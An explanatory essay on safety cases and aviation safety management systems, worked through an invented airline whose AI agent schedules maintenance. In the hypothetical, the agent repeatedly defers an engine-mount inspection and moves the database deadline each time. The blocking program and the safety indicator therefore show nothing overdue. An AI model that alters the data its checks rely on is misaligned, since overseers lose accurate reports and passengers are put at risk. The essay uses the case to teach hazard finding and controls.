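# Safety cases and safety management systems as ways of finding hazards in AI systems

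## Hazards, risk and two ways of managing them

Safety engineering aims to keep machines, plants and procedures from hurting people. Two of its tools are the safety case and the safety management system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety management system, or SMS, is the standing set of duties, procedures and feedback that an organisation uses to find and control hazards. Nuclear operators, airlines, railways and oil companies have used one or both for decades. Developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available) have begun to borrow from them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their published safety frameworks, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

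In this invented example, an airline with sixty aircraft has handed its maintenance planning to an AI agent, a model that acts through the airline's own software instead of only answering questions. Each aircraft has a long list of maintenance tasks, with deadlines in days, flying hours or landings. The agent uses the list, the flight programme and the hangar bookings to assign each task a night and a place, and it may defer a task when the hangar is full. A broken reading light can wait, but an inspection for cracks in an engine mount cannot wait long. The main hazard is that an aircraft flies with a safety-critical inspection overdue. The figures given below for the airline and the agent are also invented.

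### Hazard, risk and failure

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. At the airline, the hazard is the aircraft in service with its inspection overdue. The hazardous event is the engine mount breaking in flight because of a crack that the inspection would have caught. The harm is any resulting injury to people on board or on the ground.

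The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for international flying, defines a hazard as any condition or object that could cause *or contribute to* an accident or incident (*Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19*, 2025). An overdue inspection is a hazard under this definition because it could contribute to an accident, even though it breaks nothing by itself.

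Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break the likelihood down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has begun. If each figure is conditional on the one before, they multiply:

P(crash on a flight) = P(inspection overdue) × P(mount breaks, if overdue) × P(crew cannot recover, if it breaks)

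Suppose that one flight in 10,000 leaves with the inspection overdue, that the mount breaks on one in 10,000 of those flights, and that the crew fails to recover one time in ten. The result is one crash in a billion flights. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would expect one crash from this cause in 10,000 years. If the agent became careless and one flight in 100 left overdue, the airline would expect one in 100 years. The actual risk would be higher still, because the mount is more likely to break the longer a crack goes unseen.

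The arithmetic also shows why measuring an AI model's capabilities is not enough to measure risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that published risk estimates for AI largely stop at capability scores. They argue that a capability is a source of risk, and that its score is one input to a risk estimate, which should be expressed in units of harm and likelihood. The airline could not predict from the scheduling agent's score on a planning benchmark how many aircraft will fly overdue, let alone how many mounts will break.

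Engineers use the term *failure mode*, which ISO/IEC do not define, for a particular way in which a system or part can go wrong. The agent might read 03/04 as the third of April when the mechanic meant the fourth of March. It might drop a task while merging two records for the same aircraft. The hangar database might give it yesterday's bookings. These three failure modes all lead to the same hazard.

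A hazard doesn't require a failure, though. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its own staff, includes loud noise and water on a staircase among its examples of hazards. A machine can run exactly to specification and still deafen the person beside it. The agent can also create a hazard while following its instructions. Suppose the airline has told it to cancel as few flights as possible and allowed it to defer an inspection by ten days whenever the hangar is full, but nobody has specified that it may do so only once. The agent defers the same inspection three times, records each deferral accurately, cancels no flights, and leaves an aircraft in service for a month past the inspection date. An engineer who asks how each component could fail will not find this hazard, because it doesn't involve a component failure.

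AI researchers call the fault in the airline's instructions goal misspecification, meaning that the stated objective leaves out something its authors wanted. Feakins and colleagues treat it as a well-established hazard, and they complain that some work on AI safety is limited to harms above a catastrophic threshold, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it crosses that threshold, and who decides where the threshold is. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the threshold concerns severity, which is one of the two components of risk, so the hazard exists both above and below it. The question of who sets the threshold is harder to answer.

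### From finding a hazard to living with it

Safety engineers work in a cycle. In the procedure that ISO/IEC recommend, the analyst first identifies who will use the system, whom else it affects, its intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is anything the supplier never intended but could predict from ordinary human behaviour, for example a planner at two in the morning approving every deferral unread. The analyst then lists the hazards for each stage from installation to disposal, estimates the risk from each, and compares it with the tolerable risk, which is the level that people accept in a particular context given the current values of society. If the risk is too high, the engineers reduce it and repeat the cycle.

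The preferred way to control a risk is to change the design, followed by adding guards and protective devices, and then by giving users information. ISO/IEC prefer this order because protection built into the design tends to keep working, whereas even good guards can fail or be bypassed, and people do not always follow instructions. The airline could remove the agent's authority to defer safety-critical inspections. Failing that, it could install a separate program that blocks the release of any aircraft with an overdue inspection. Training planners would be the weakest option. Controls can also create new risks. For example, a program that automatically grounds aircraft puts pressure on mechanics to sign off inspections hurriedly, and the analyst has to rate that risk too.

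The risk that remains after the controls are in place is called residual risk, and somebody has to accept it. Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner", or duty holder, who either takes responsibility for this risk or spends more to reduce it. Engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of the known hazards, their controls and the person responsible for each. At the airline, the entry for overdue inspections should name a manager who can ground aircraft.

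The next step is monitoring, because estimates can be wrong and circumstances change. ISO/IEC warn that having few or no recorded accidents does not necessarily mean the risk is low, and the airline example shows why. With the careless agent, the airline should expect one crash in a hundred years, so it could run a schedule a hundred times more dangerous than planned and most probably see no crash for decades. Overdue flights are far more frequent, at about ten a year with the careful agent and nearly three a day with the careless one. Each is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and an airline that counts them will notice the change within a week.

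How far to reduce a risk is a matter of policy. British regulators use the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, which HSE trace to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment against the National Coal Board. Whoever is responsible for the risk must take a further measure unless the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits. HSE give the extreme examples of spending £1m to save five people from bruised knees, which is plainly disproportionate, and spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which plainly isn't. Inspectors usually compare the controls with established good practice, but a new technology may have none, so they must then weigh risk against cost from first principles. HSE admit that harm will still sometimes happen under ALARP.

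Feakins and colleagues offer ALARP as a way to handle a problem with AI risk, which is that the severity looks infinite if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. It is doubtful that ALARP helps, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. The test would therefore require every conceivable precaution, up to not deploying the model, until somebody put a finite figure on the harm.

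### Arguing about a system, organising the people

A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting, often as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Independent assessors then look for flaws in it. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965, the year of the Act under which nuclear sites still hold their licences. Other industries followed, often after disasters. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and found the history of the method closely tied to major accidents, including the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into that explosion, wanted the safety case primarily to assure the operators themselves that they had been thorough, and only secondarily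 to satisfy a regulator.

An SMS sets out who in an organisation looks for hazards, who decides what to do about them, and how staff report problems to someone with the power to act. It contains no claim about any particular machine. ICAO divide an SMS into four components: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. They introduced the first safety management rules in 2001, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and their *Safety Management Manual* (2018) first appeared in 2006. In 2013 they gathered rules from six separate documents into Annex 19 to the convention that governs international aviation. An SMS supplements ordinary regulations and does not replace them. It can also be very small. ICAO describe a workshop that services one type of aircraft battery and has a ten-page SMS document. The owner tracks operational incidents, failed shop tests and warranty claims,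 sets an alert level for each, and acts when a figure crosses it.

Airlines that fly internationally and the maintenance organisations that work for them must have an SMS, so the invented airline would already have one when the agent arrived. Somebody would have to write the agent's safety case from scratch. A safety case has to include evidence that people will go on checking the controls once the system is in use, and the SMS provides that evidence. Sujan and colleagues report that companies also use safety cases to make their SMS more rigorous.

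Researchers disagree about whether a safety case finds hazards or only organises those that others have found. Sujan and colleagues say a safety case should show that its authors have identified all the system's risks, which presupposes a search. Touzet and colleagues hold that safety cases do not aim at a comprehensive search, and that separate risk models should supply the hazards. Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups are discussing different documents. Touzet and colleagues are referring to recent safety cases for AI models. Feakins and colleagues, who defend the older practice, also think these recent cases start too late, with a finished model and a decision about release.

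The older practice has its own failures. On 2 September 2006 fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all fourteen people on board. The original manufacturers had written a safety case for the aircraft under contract and concluded that it was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that some 40% of the risks in the case were still open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one, and that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write it. But a better safety case would not have been enough, because the Nimrod fleet had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s that had not alarmed anyone. The organisation failed to act on these warnings, which is the kind of lapse an SMS exists to prevent.

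The Nimrod's hazard was at least visible. ISO/IEC point out that "safe" can only mean protected from *recognised* hazards, and a new kind of system is likely to have some that nobody has recognised. It will also have unlisted failure modes, which are ways of going wrong that nobody has identified for that system. At the airline, an analyst working on the safety case might discover the repeated deferrals by asking what the agent does when the hangar stays full for a month. A mechanic might discover them by seeing the same inspection postponed a third time and reporting it through the SMS. Both might also miss them. Which hazards does each instrument find, and what happens to the ones that neither finds?

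## What a safety case contains

The usual British definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. Its *Safety Case*, a glossary entry taken from the ministry's main safety standard, describes "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it covers the system only in a "given application" and a "given operating environment".

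In a safety case, an argument is a series of connected claims that leads to an overall claim. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims and can include test results, engineering analyses, inspections and audits. "Valid" has a looser meaning here than in formal logic, where the conclusion of a valid argument must be true if its premises are. Hawkins (2025) points out in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that most safety arguments are inductive, so even good evidence makes the conclusion probable, not certain.

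The "given application" is the job. The invented airline's agent decides which night each maintenance task is done, and a safety case for that job would not cover the agent if the airline also let it diagnose faults. The "operating environment" is everything around the job, in this case one hangar, its bookings database and a planner on duty each night. An airline that used the same agent without a night planner would need a different case. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, holds that nobody can argue that something is safe without a context, and gives a house-brick as an example. He also counts a set of operating procedures as a "system", so the airline's case should cover what the planners do as well as the software.

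### Why evidence needs an argument

Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and found that authors often neglected the argument. They would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to one unwanted event) but barely explain how these related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess.

Suppose the airline's engineers run the agent on 10,000 simulated flights, about five weeks of flying, and no aircraft leaves with a safety-critical inspection overdue. The airline wants to claim that at most one flight in 10,000 will leave overdue. The clean result looks like proof, but it falls short even as statistics. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is

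(1 − *p*)^10,000

which is still about 5% when *p* is three in 10,000. At the customary 95% confidence, then, the test rules out only rates above three times the airline's target. The engineers would need a clean run of about 30,000 flights, and even that treats each flight as an independent trial. In reality an overdue aircraft stays overdue on every flight until somebody inspects it, so the flights carry less information than the formula assumes.

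The simulated hangar may also have had free nights too often. If there was always one within ten days, the agent never had a reason to defer the same inspection twice, and the test could not have exposed the repeated deferrals. To use the test report to support the claim, somebody has to argue that the simulated hangar fills up as often as the real one, that the deadlines in the database are right, and that the run was long enough. Once these arguments are written down, an assessor can dispute each of them. In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the reason that links data to a claim a *warrant*, and Hawkins traces all the current notations for safety arguments back to him.

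The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks the arguments in a safety case in a general order of merit. Deterministic arguments, such as formal proofs, come first, followed by statistical arguments and then independent review. Indirect arguments, for example that the staff were competent and followed the right process, come last.

### Drawing the argument

Engineers can write an argument in ordinary prose, and for a short one that works well. Long ones tend to sink under cross-references. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s so that readers could see which claim rests on what. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main parts:

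- A goal (a rectangle) is a claim, written as a sentence that is either true or false.
- A strategy (a parallelogram) explains how a group of smaller goals supports a larger one.
- A solution (a circle) refers to an item of evidence. It makes no claim, so an author would write "fault tree for hazard H1" and not "hazard H1 is unlikely".
- Context fixes the scope or the meaning of a term, often by pointing to another document.
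- An assumption (an oval marked A) is a statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported.
- A justification (an oval marked J) gives the reason for choosing a particular goal or strategy.

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. An assumption attached to a strategy applies to everything below it, so one false assumption can undermine a whole branch. The Working Group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that it is true.

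The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), developed by the safety-case software company Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* uses only these three parts and puts scope and definitions inside the claim. An argument in CAE plays the same role as a strategy in GSN. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a CAE argument as a rule that connects what we know to the claim we are examining.

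Adelard allow authors to omit the argument and link evidence directly to the claim when the step is simple or the audience knows it well. This exception is easy to misuse. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE template for AI models in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Their criticism seems right, because the step from a set of test scores to "no risk" is neither simple nor familiar.

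Hawkins calls GSN the most commonly used notation for safety arguments. The most quoted figure, from 2014, is that 75% of British military aircraft have a GSN-based safety case. It comes from *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, which the University of York submitted to a national research assessment to show that its work had affected industry. York invented the notation and took the figure from Adelard, which makes software for drawing GSN diagrams, so both had an interest in a high number. But there is plenty of other evidence of wide use. York lists uses in air traffic control, railways, oil and gas, medical devices, and the driverless pods at Heathrow's Terminal 5. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), for the British military jet, has an annex teaching readers the symbols.

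The 75% figure measures the number of diagrams, not their quality. Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, complained of consultants' GSN charts that were yards long and had become an end in themselves. The Ministry of Defence does not require GSN and tells its staff not to regard cases in other forms as inferior.

### A safety case for the scheduling agent

Here is a small GSN case for the airline's agent, written out in words. Its two hazards are the overdue inspection and the agent booking two jobs on the same aircraft that are dangerous to do at the same time, such as work inside an open fuel tank and a test that needs the electrical power on.

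- **Goal 1.** The agent is acceptably safe for planning maintenance on the airline's sixty aircraft.
  - *Context 1.* "The agent" means one named version of the model, with its instructions and software permissions.
  - *Context 2.* The agent works with one hangar, and a planner is on duty every night.
  - *Context 3.* "Acceptably safe" means that the risk from each identified hazard passes the ALARP test.
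- **Strategy 1.** Argue over each hazard in the hazard log.
  - *Context 4.* The hazard log, at its current issue.
  - *Assumption 1.* The log contains every credible hazard.
  - *Justification 1.* The hazards have different causes and different controls.
- **Goal 2.** The risk from flying with a safety-critical inspection overdue is ALARP.
  - *Solution 1.* Results of 2,000 attempts to release an overdue aircraft past the separate blocking program.
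  - *Solution 2.* Audit of the database's deadlines against the manufacturer's schedule.
  - *Assumption 2.* The agent cannot change the deadlines that the blocking program reads.
- **Goal 3.** The risk to mechanics from incompatible jobs is ALARP.
  - *Solution 3.* Results of tests in which the agent tried to book each forbidden pair of jobs.
  - *Solution 4.* Hangar supervisors' records of their nightly checks.
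  - *Assumption 3.* The manufacturer's list of forbidden pairs is up to date.

Assumption 2 needs close checking because the agent might record a deferral by moving the deadline in the database. The blocking program would then treat the inspection as on time and release the aircraft, each time the agent deferred it. The control could pass all 2,000 tests and still fail to stop repeated deferrals. Because the assumption is written down, an assessor can ask what supports it. The Ministry of Defence advises projects to replace assumptions with evidence as they go along. The airline could do so here by testing whether the agent's account can write to that part of the database.

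Goal 2 has another gap. ALARP requires the airline to consider further measures, and the case doesn't show that it has. The obvious one is to take away the agent's authority to defer safety-critical inspections. If that would only add a few calls to the night planner, the airline has to do it. Writing the case would then have led to a change in the agent, which Hawkins thinks is much of the point of writing one.

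### Where the hazards come in

Hazard identification enters this case in only two places, Context 4 and Assumption 1. Context 4 brings in the hazard log, and each entry in the log becomes a goal. Assumption 1 is that the log includes every hazard the agent really has. Goals 2 and 3 cover everything in the log, but they support Goal 1 only if Assumption 1 is true. If the log is missing a hazard, Goals 2 and 3 can both be true while Goal 1 is false.

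The Working Group's example of an assumption is that engineers have identified all credible hazards. This is honest, but it leaves the most important statement in the case unsupported. Hawkins handles it better in his worked example, an insulin pump. The pump's log starts with three hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The developers then challenge their own argument. (Other authors call such a challenge a defeater, a specific reason to doubt part of the case.) One challenge is that the log may be incomplete. Another is that it omits allergic reactions, which patients have had to the materials in earlier pumps. The developers add allergy to the log and a fourth goal to the case.

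To address any other missing hazards, Hawkins replaces the assumption with a separate claim that there is sufficient confidence in the log's completeness. The developers support this claim by showing that they defined a rigorous process for finding hazards, that qualified people followed it, and that others reviewed the result. He also asks for a reporting scheme so that users can add hazards that appear only after the pump is in service.

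This is a limited improvement. The whole case depends on this claim, which is supported by process and competence, the kind of support the Ministry of Defence ranks lowest. Hawkins's developers learned about the allergies from years of experience with other pumps, and the airline has no such history with scheduling agents. The Ministry also warns that reviewers find it harder to spot what an argument omits than to check what it includes. Writing the airline's case did expose a way around the blocking program, but only because overdue inspections were already in the log. If a hazard is missing from the log, the case has no branch about it to examine, and somebody has to find it through a separate analysis or by noticing trouble in the hangar.

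### Reports, certificates and system cards

A safety case is easy to confuse with related documents such as test reports and certificates. A test report gives the conditions and results of a test. In the airline's safety case it is a solution, but the same report could support several different claims or none. A certificate records that an authority accepted a system, usually against a standard and on a particular date. It does not give the reasoning, so an engineer who wants to alter the system cannot learn from it which features the decision depended on.

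A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran, and the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues think such cards are a useful start on hazard logging. The airline could cite the card for its agent's underlying model as evidence of, for instance, how often the model ignores an instruction. But the developer knows nothing about the airline's hangar, its deadlines or its blocking program, so it cannot argue that the agent is safe there.

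The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the report that summarises the case's arguments. Kelly goes further and says that a company can have a document called the Safety Case but no safety case, if the document contains no compelling argument.

### Who has to make the argument

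Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator writes detailed rules, such as a construction code for pressure vessels, and the operator shows that it has followed them. Under goal-setting regulation, the regulator states the result it wants, the operator must argue that it has achieved it, and the regulator challenges that argument. Kelly describes a marked shift in Europe from the first approach to the second after accidents such as the Piper Alpha explosion and the Clapham rail crash. He writes that the companies involved had safety standards and some knowledge of the dangers, but had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically.

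A prescriptive rule for the airline might forbid deferring a safety-critical inspection more than once. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon, and the rule would have prevented the repeated deferrals. However, only someone who had already thought of repeated deferrals could have written it. A goal-setting rule would require the airline to show that the risk from overdue inspections is ALARP, whatever the cause. The people who know the agent and the hangar best would then have to search for the causes, which is an advantage with a new technology. But those people also want to use the agent, so the regulator needs enough expertise to find the flaws in their argument, and such expertise is scarce when the technology is new.

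In practice, safety cases and prescriptive rules are combined. Kelly regards a prescriptive rule as a safety argument that a third party has already made, and he expects a safety case to address every applicable rule. In his outline safety case for a car's braking system, the manufacturer argues separately that it has addressed all the hazards, that the brakes comply with the law and the relevant standards, and that they are safer than existing brakes.

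### From design to retirement

Engineers used to write the safety case after the design was finished. Kelly describes the problems this caused at a British Nuclear Fuels plant in Sellafield. The design team completed a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards serious enough to rule out a convincing case. The team redesigned the plant, again without considering the safety case, and the new proposal had other serious problems. The team produced an acceptable design only at the third redesign, when it included the safety case in the design requirements.

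Starting a safety case late also weakens its argument. Its writers have to defend the design they are given, so they tend to argue that a failure is improbable when an earlier change could have made it impossible. By then, people may also have forgotten why they made particular choices. British military standards have therefore called for a preliminary case once the requirements are settled, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before the system enters service. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the operators presented safety cases before loading fuel, before generating power, and before supplying the national grid.

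Work on the safety case continues after the system enters service, partly because some of the evidence doesn't exist until then. The hangar supervisors cannot record their nightly checks (Solution 4) until the agent starts booking jobs. Circumstances also change, so engineers have to update the safety case. Kelly and McDermid (2001), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, argue that engineers struggle to update conventional safety cases because they cannot see how the parts depend on one another. Their method uses GSN to trace the effects of a change.

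AI makes this harder. Lee and colleagues note that many applications run on other companies' large models, whose updates the system's owner may not control. If the supplier replaced the model inside the airline's agent, Context 1 would immediately be out of date, and the airline could no longer rely on its five weeks of simulated flights, which tested a different model. The blocking program's test results would still be valid, because that program works the same way whichever model does the scheduling. This is a good reason to base as much of the argument as possible on controls outside the model.

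The safety case has to apply until the airline retires the agent, and it has to cover the retirement itself. Some aircraft will still have inspections that the agent deferred, and whoever takes over the planning needs to know which inspections those are.

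## What a safety management system contains

The safety case for the airline's scheduling agent assumed that the hazard log was complete. Keeping that log up to date is part of the airline's safety management system (SMS). ICAO defines an SMS as "a systematic approach to managing safety", including the necessary structures, responsibilities and procedures, and divides it into four components and twelve elements. According to ICAO's guidance for companies, all twelve elements apply to every organisation that must have an SMS, however small.

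| Component | Element | What somebody has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, objectives and resources | Management commitment | Sign a safety policy that promises resources, explains how to report, and defines unacceptable behaviour; set safety objectives |
| | Accountability and responsibilities | Name the accountable executive; decide which managers may accept which risks |
| | Key safety personnel | Appoint a safety manager |
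| | Emergency planning | Make the emergency plan fit those of the airports and companies involved |
| | Documentation | Write an SMS manual and keep records |
| Risk management | Hazard identification | Look for hazards, both after events and before them |
| | Assessment and mitigation | Rate the risk from each hazard and control it |
| Safety assurance | Measurement and monitoring | Track safety performance and check that controls work |
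| | Management of change | Spot changes that could affect risk, and assess them |
| | Continual improvement | Review whether the SMS itself works |
| Promotion | Training | Train staff for their part in the SMS |
| | Communication | Pass on safety-critical information; explain why procedures change |

The accountable executive is a single named person, who may delegate tasks but not the accountability. The safety manager runs the SMS and may have other duties that don't conflict with that role. At the airline, the head of maintenance planning would be a bad choice for safety manager, because that person's costs rise whenever somebody restricts the agent.

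### Finding hazards

Hazard identification can be reactive or proactive. In the reactive method, investigators start from an accident or incident and work back to the hazards that contributed to it. In the proactive method, staff collect data on minor events and normal operations and look for hazards that could cause an accident. These data come from staff reports, audits and routine recordings, such as those airlines make of ordinary flights.

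The scheduling agent's routine data would be a log of every booking and deferral. The log is easy to collect, but it contains thousands of harmless deferrals, and an analyst has to know what pattern to look for. A mechanic, by contrast, may notice something odd without looking for it.

Suppose a mechanic opens the work card for an engine-mount inspection one night and recognises it. The agent has already deferred this inspection three times because the hangar was full. The due date on an old printout was 24 days ago, but the date in the database is six days from now, because the agent added ten days to the deadline at each deferral. At the airline's usual rate, the aircraft has made about 110 flights since the inspection was due. The mechanic tells the night planner, who realises that he approved all three deferrals without opening them.

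ICAO accepts that nobody can identify every conceivable hazard. It expects companies to find the significant and reasonably foreseeable ones. It calls an occurrence foreseeable if any reasonable person could have expected it in the same circumstances. This standard is hard to apply to an AI scheduling agent, because few people have enough experience with one to know what to expect.

### Protected reporting

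The mechanic can report the discovery at no risk to herself, but the planner would be admitting a mistake. His report would be more useful because it would explain why the human check failed. The agent sends him forty deferrals a night, and the approval screen doesn't show the original due date or the number of earlier deferrals. If he keeps quiet, the airline may correct the agent but keep relying on an approval step that doesn't work.

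The aviation industry addresses this problem with a just culture, in which an organisation punishes deliberate or reckless conduct but not honest mistakes. ICAO suggests a "reasonableness test" of whether someone with the same training and experience might have done the same thing. Most planners with forty approvals a night probably would have, so the planner should be safe from punishment, but a planner who recorded an inspection that never happened would not be. The safety policy has to state when disciplinary action will not apply, so that people can judge their risk of punishment before they report.

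A reporting system can be anonymous or confidential. If a planner at an airline reports an event anonymously, nobody can ask him what his screen showed or tell him what happened next. In a confidential system, a designated custodian knows who he is and can do both. The International Civil Aviation Organization usually takes a shift from anonymous to confidential reports as a sign that trust is growing. But if the airline has only one planner on duty each night, anyone who learns the date of the event can work out who reported it.

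ICAO requires governments to keep voluntary reports out of disciplinary, civil, administrative and criminal proceedings, and to withhold them from the public. But a designated authority may lift this protection if the facts reasonably suggest that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime caused the event. It may also do so if justice or safety requires the report's release and the benefits outweigh the damage to future reporting. The planner cannot know in advance how an official will weigh the benefits against the damage.

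ICAO recommends, but does not require, the same protection for mandatory reports, which governments typically demand for more serious events. Governments may also use any report for corrective action. If the regulator orders the planner to retrain, he may well feel punished, even if that isn't the purpose.

### Rating the risk

Suppose both of them report. The airline grounds the aircraft that night, inspects the mount and finds it sound. The safety manager's staff then compare every deadline in the database with the manufacturer's schedule and find four more overdue inspections. The hazard log already lists "overdue inspection", so they add repeated deferral as a new cause and reassess the risk.

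Many organisations rate risk with a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. This is the example in ICAO's manual, combined with their table of what each rating means:

| Likelihood | A: Catastrophic | B: Hazardous | C: Major | D: Minor | E: Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4: Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
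| 3: Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2: Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1: Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The severity rating uses the worst foreseeable outcome. A broken engine mount could destroy the aircraft and kill many people, so the analyst chooses A. The likelihood rating is for the crash, not the overdue inspection. The analyst knows that mounts of this type have broken in rare cases at other airlines, so she chooses 3, "unlikely to occur, but possible". The combined rating is 3A, which is intolerable, so the airline must reduce the risk immediately or stop using the agent.

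A colleague might choose level 2 instead, because no mount has ever broken at this airline and the description of level 2 includes "not known to have occurred". That would make the rating 2A, which is tolerable if the airline has controls in place and a manager accepts the risk. The decision to switch off the agent therefore depends on whose accident history the analyst consults. This is a particular problem for new technology, because it has almost no accident history yet.

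The matrix is also too coarse to show some large changes in risk. An agent careless enough to make a crash a hundred times more likely could get the same 2A rating as a careful one, because the airline would probably have seen no crash with either.

Defining the likelihood levels by numbers removes some of the ambiguity but can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is one accident per million flights. A hazard that causes 1.1 accidents per million flights and kills two people each time is rated 3A, which is intolerable. A hazard that causes 0.9 accidents per million flights and kills 200 people each time is rated 2A, which is tolerable, although it kills about eighty times as many people per flight. Both are rated A for severity because the catastrophic category covers any accident with multiple deaths.

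Ratings also depend on how finely the analyst divides the hazards. If three of the agent's failure modes each cause 0.5 crashes per million flights, each is rated 2A, which is tolerable, when entered separately. Together they cause 1.5 crashes per million flights, which is rated 3A. An analyst under pressure to keep the agent running could get a tolerable rating by splitting the entry.

ICAO presents its tables only as examples for organisations to adapt, and advises analysts to consider how reliable the underlying data are. Analysts can use the matrix to decide quickly which of two hundred hazards to examine first, but it is a poor way to decide whether the risk from any one of them is low enough.

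### Controlling it, and managing the change

ICAO divides controls into those that avoid the activity, those that reduce its frequency or the severity of its consequences, and those that isolate its effects. It wants the airline to compare the options on nine points, including cost, durability and any new hazards. Here the airline chooses three controls. It removes the agent's authority to defer safety-critical inspections, gives the blocking program its own copy of the deadlines, which the agent cannot alter, and redesigns the approval screen to show the original due date and every earlier deferral.

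Each control needs an owner. ICAO's list of what a hazard log usually contains includes the person who identified the hazard, but not the person responsible for controlling it. The airline should record both, or the entry could stay open for years with only the mechanic's name on it. Here the owner is the director of maintenance, who has a month to put the controls in place and the authority to ground aircraft until they are.

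The controls are changes too, so they have to go through management of change, in which the airline identifies any change that could affect risk and deals with the resulting hazards before making it. For example, without deferrals, a full hangar will force someone to postpone another job or ground an aircraft, and mechanics may have to rush. ICAO warns that procedures written without the people who will use them may not work in practice, so the planner and the mechanic should help design the new ones. Copenhagen Airport assesses the risk of every change, and ICAO offers the airport's template as an example.

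The airline should have gone through the same process when it introduced the agent. A review then might have exposed the repeated deferrals. But people can only review changes they notice. The agent's supplier might update the underlying model without telling the airline, so the airline's contract should require advance notice. The planner's habit of approving everything unread probably developed over several months, and nobody decided to change the procedure.

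### Checking that it worked

The airline now has to find out whether the controls work, which is the purpose of safety assurance. It already had a safety performance indicator, the number of flights made with a safety-critical inspection overdue. The target of one flight in 10,000 allows ten such flights a year. This aircraft alone had made about 110. The indicator stayed at zero because the software took the inspection deadlines from the database, where the agent kept moving them.

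The safety manager corrects the indicator by using the manufacturer's schedule, and adds a second one that counts safety-critical inspections deferred more than once. The safety manager sets the second indicator's trigger, the value at which somebody must act, at one. Every month, staff test the blocking program by trying to release an overdue aircraft. After three months without a failure, the director of maintenance accepts the residual risk, which the analyst now rates 1A. In ICAO's example matrix, a possible catastrophe is never rated simply "acceptable", however unlikely.

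Finally, the safety manager tells the mechanic and the planner what the airline has done and why. According to ICAO, a reporting system's success depends on this kind of feedback. The engineers also have to update the safety case, which had assumed that the agent could not change the deadlines the blocking program reads.

### What Amendment 2 changed

ICAO's revised rules, Amendment 2 to Annex 19, have applied since 26 November 2026. Airlines already had to combine reactive and proactive methods. The amendment added an explicit duty to look for hazards at interfaces, where one department or company passes work to another. ICAO had already listed these hazards in its manual among the most common contributors to safety events. The scheduling agent has several interfaces, including those with its supplier, the hangar database and the night planner.

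Most of the changes to reporting apply to governments. They must now collect safety data by both proactive and reactive methods and add mandatory reports to the same system as their other data. They must also classify reports in line with standard categories, which was previously only recommended, and look in the data for practices that produced good results. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation for regulators in the Middle East, lists a new recommendation that governments periodically review hazards from emerging issues. AI agents in maintenance planning would be an obvious issue to review.

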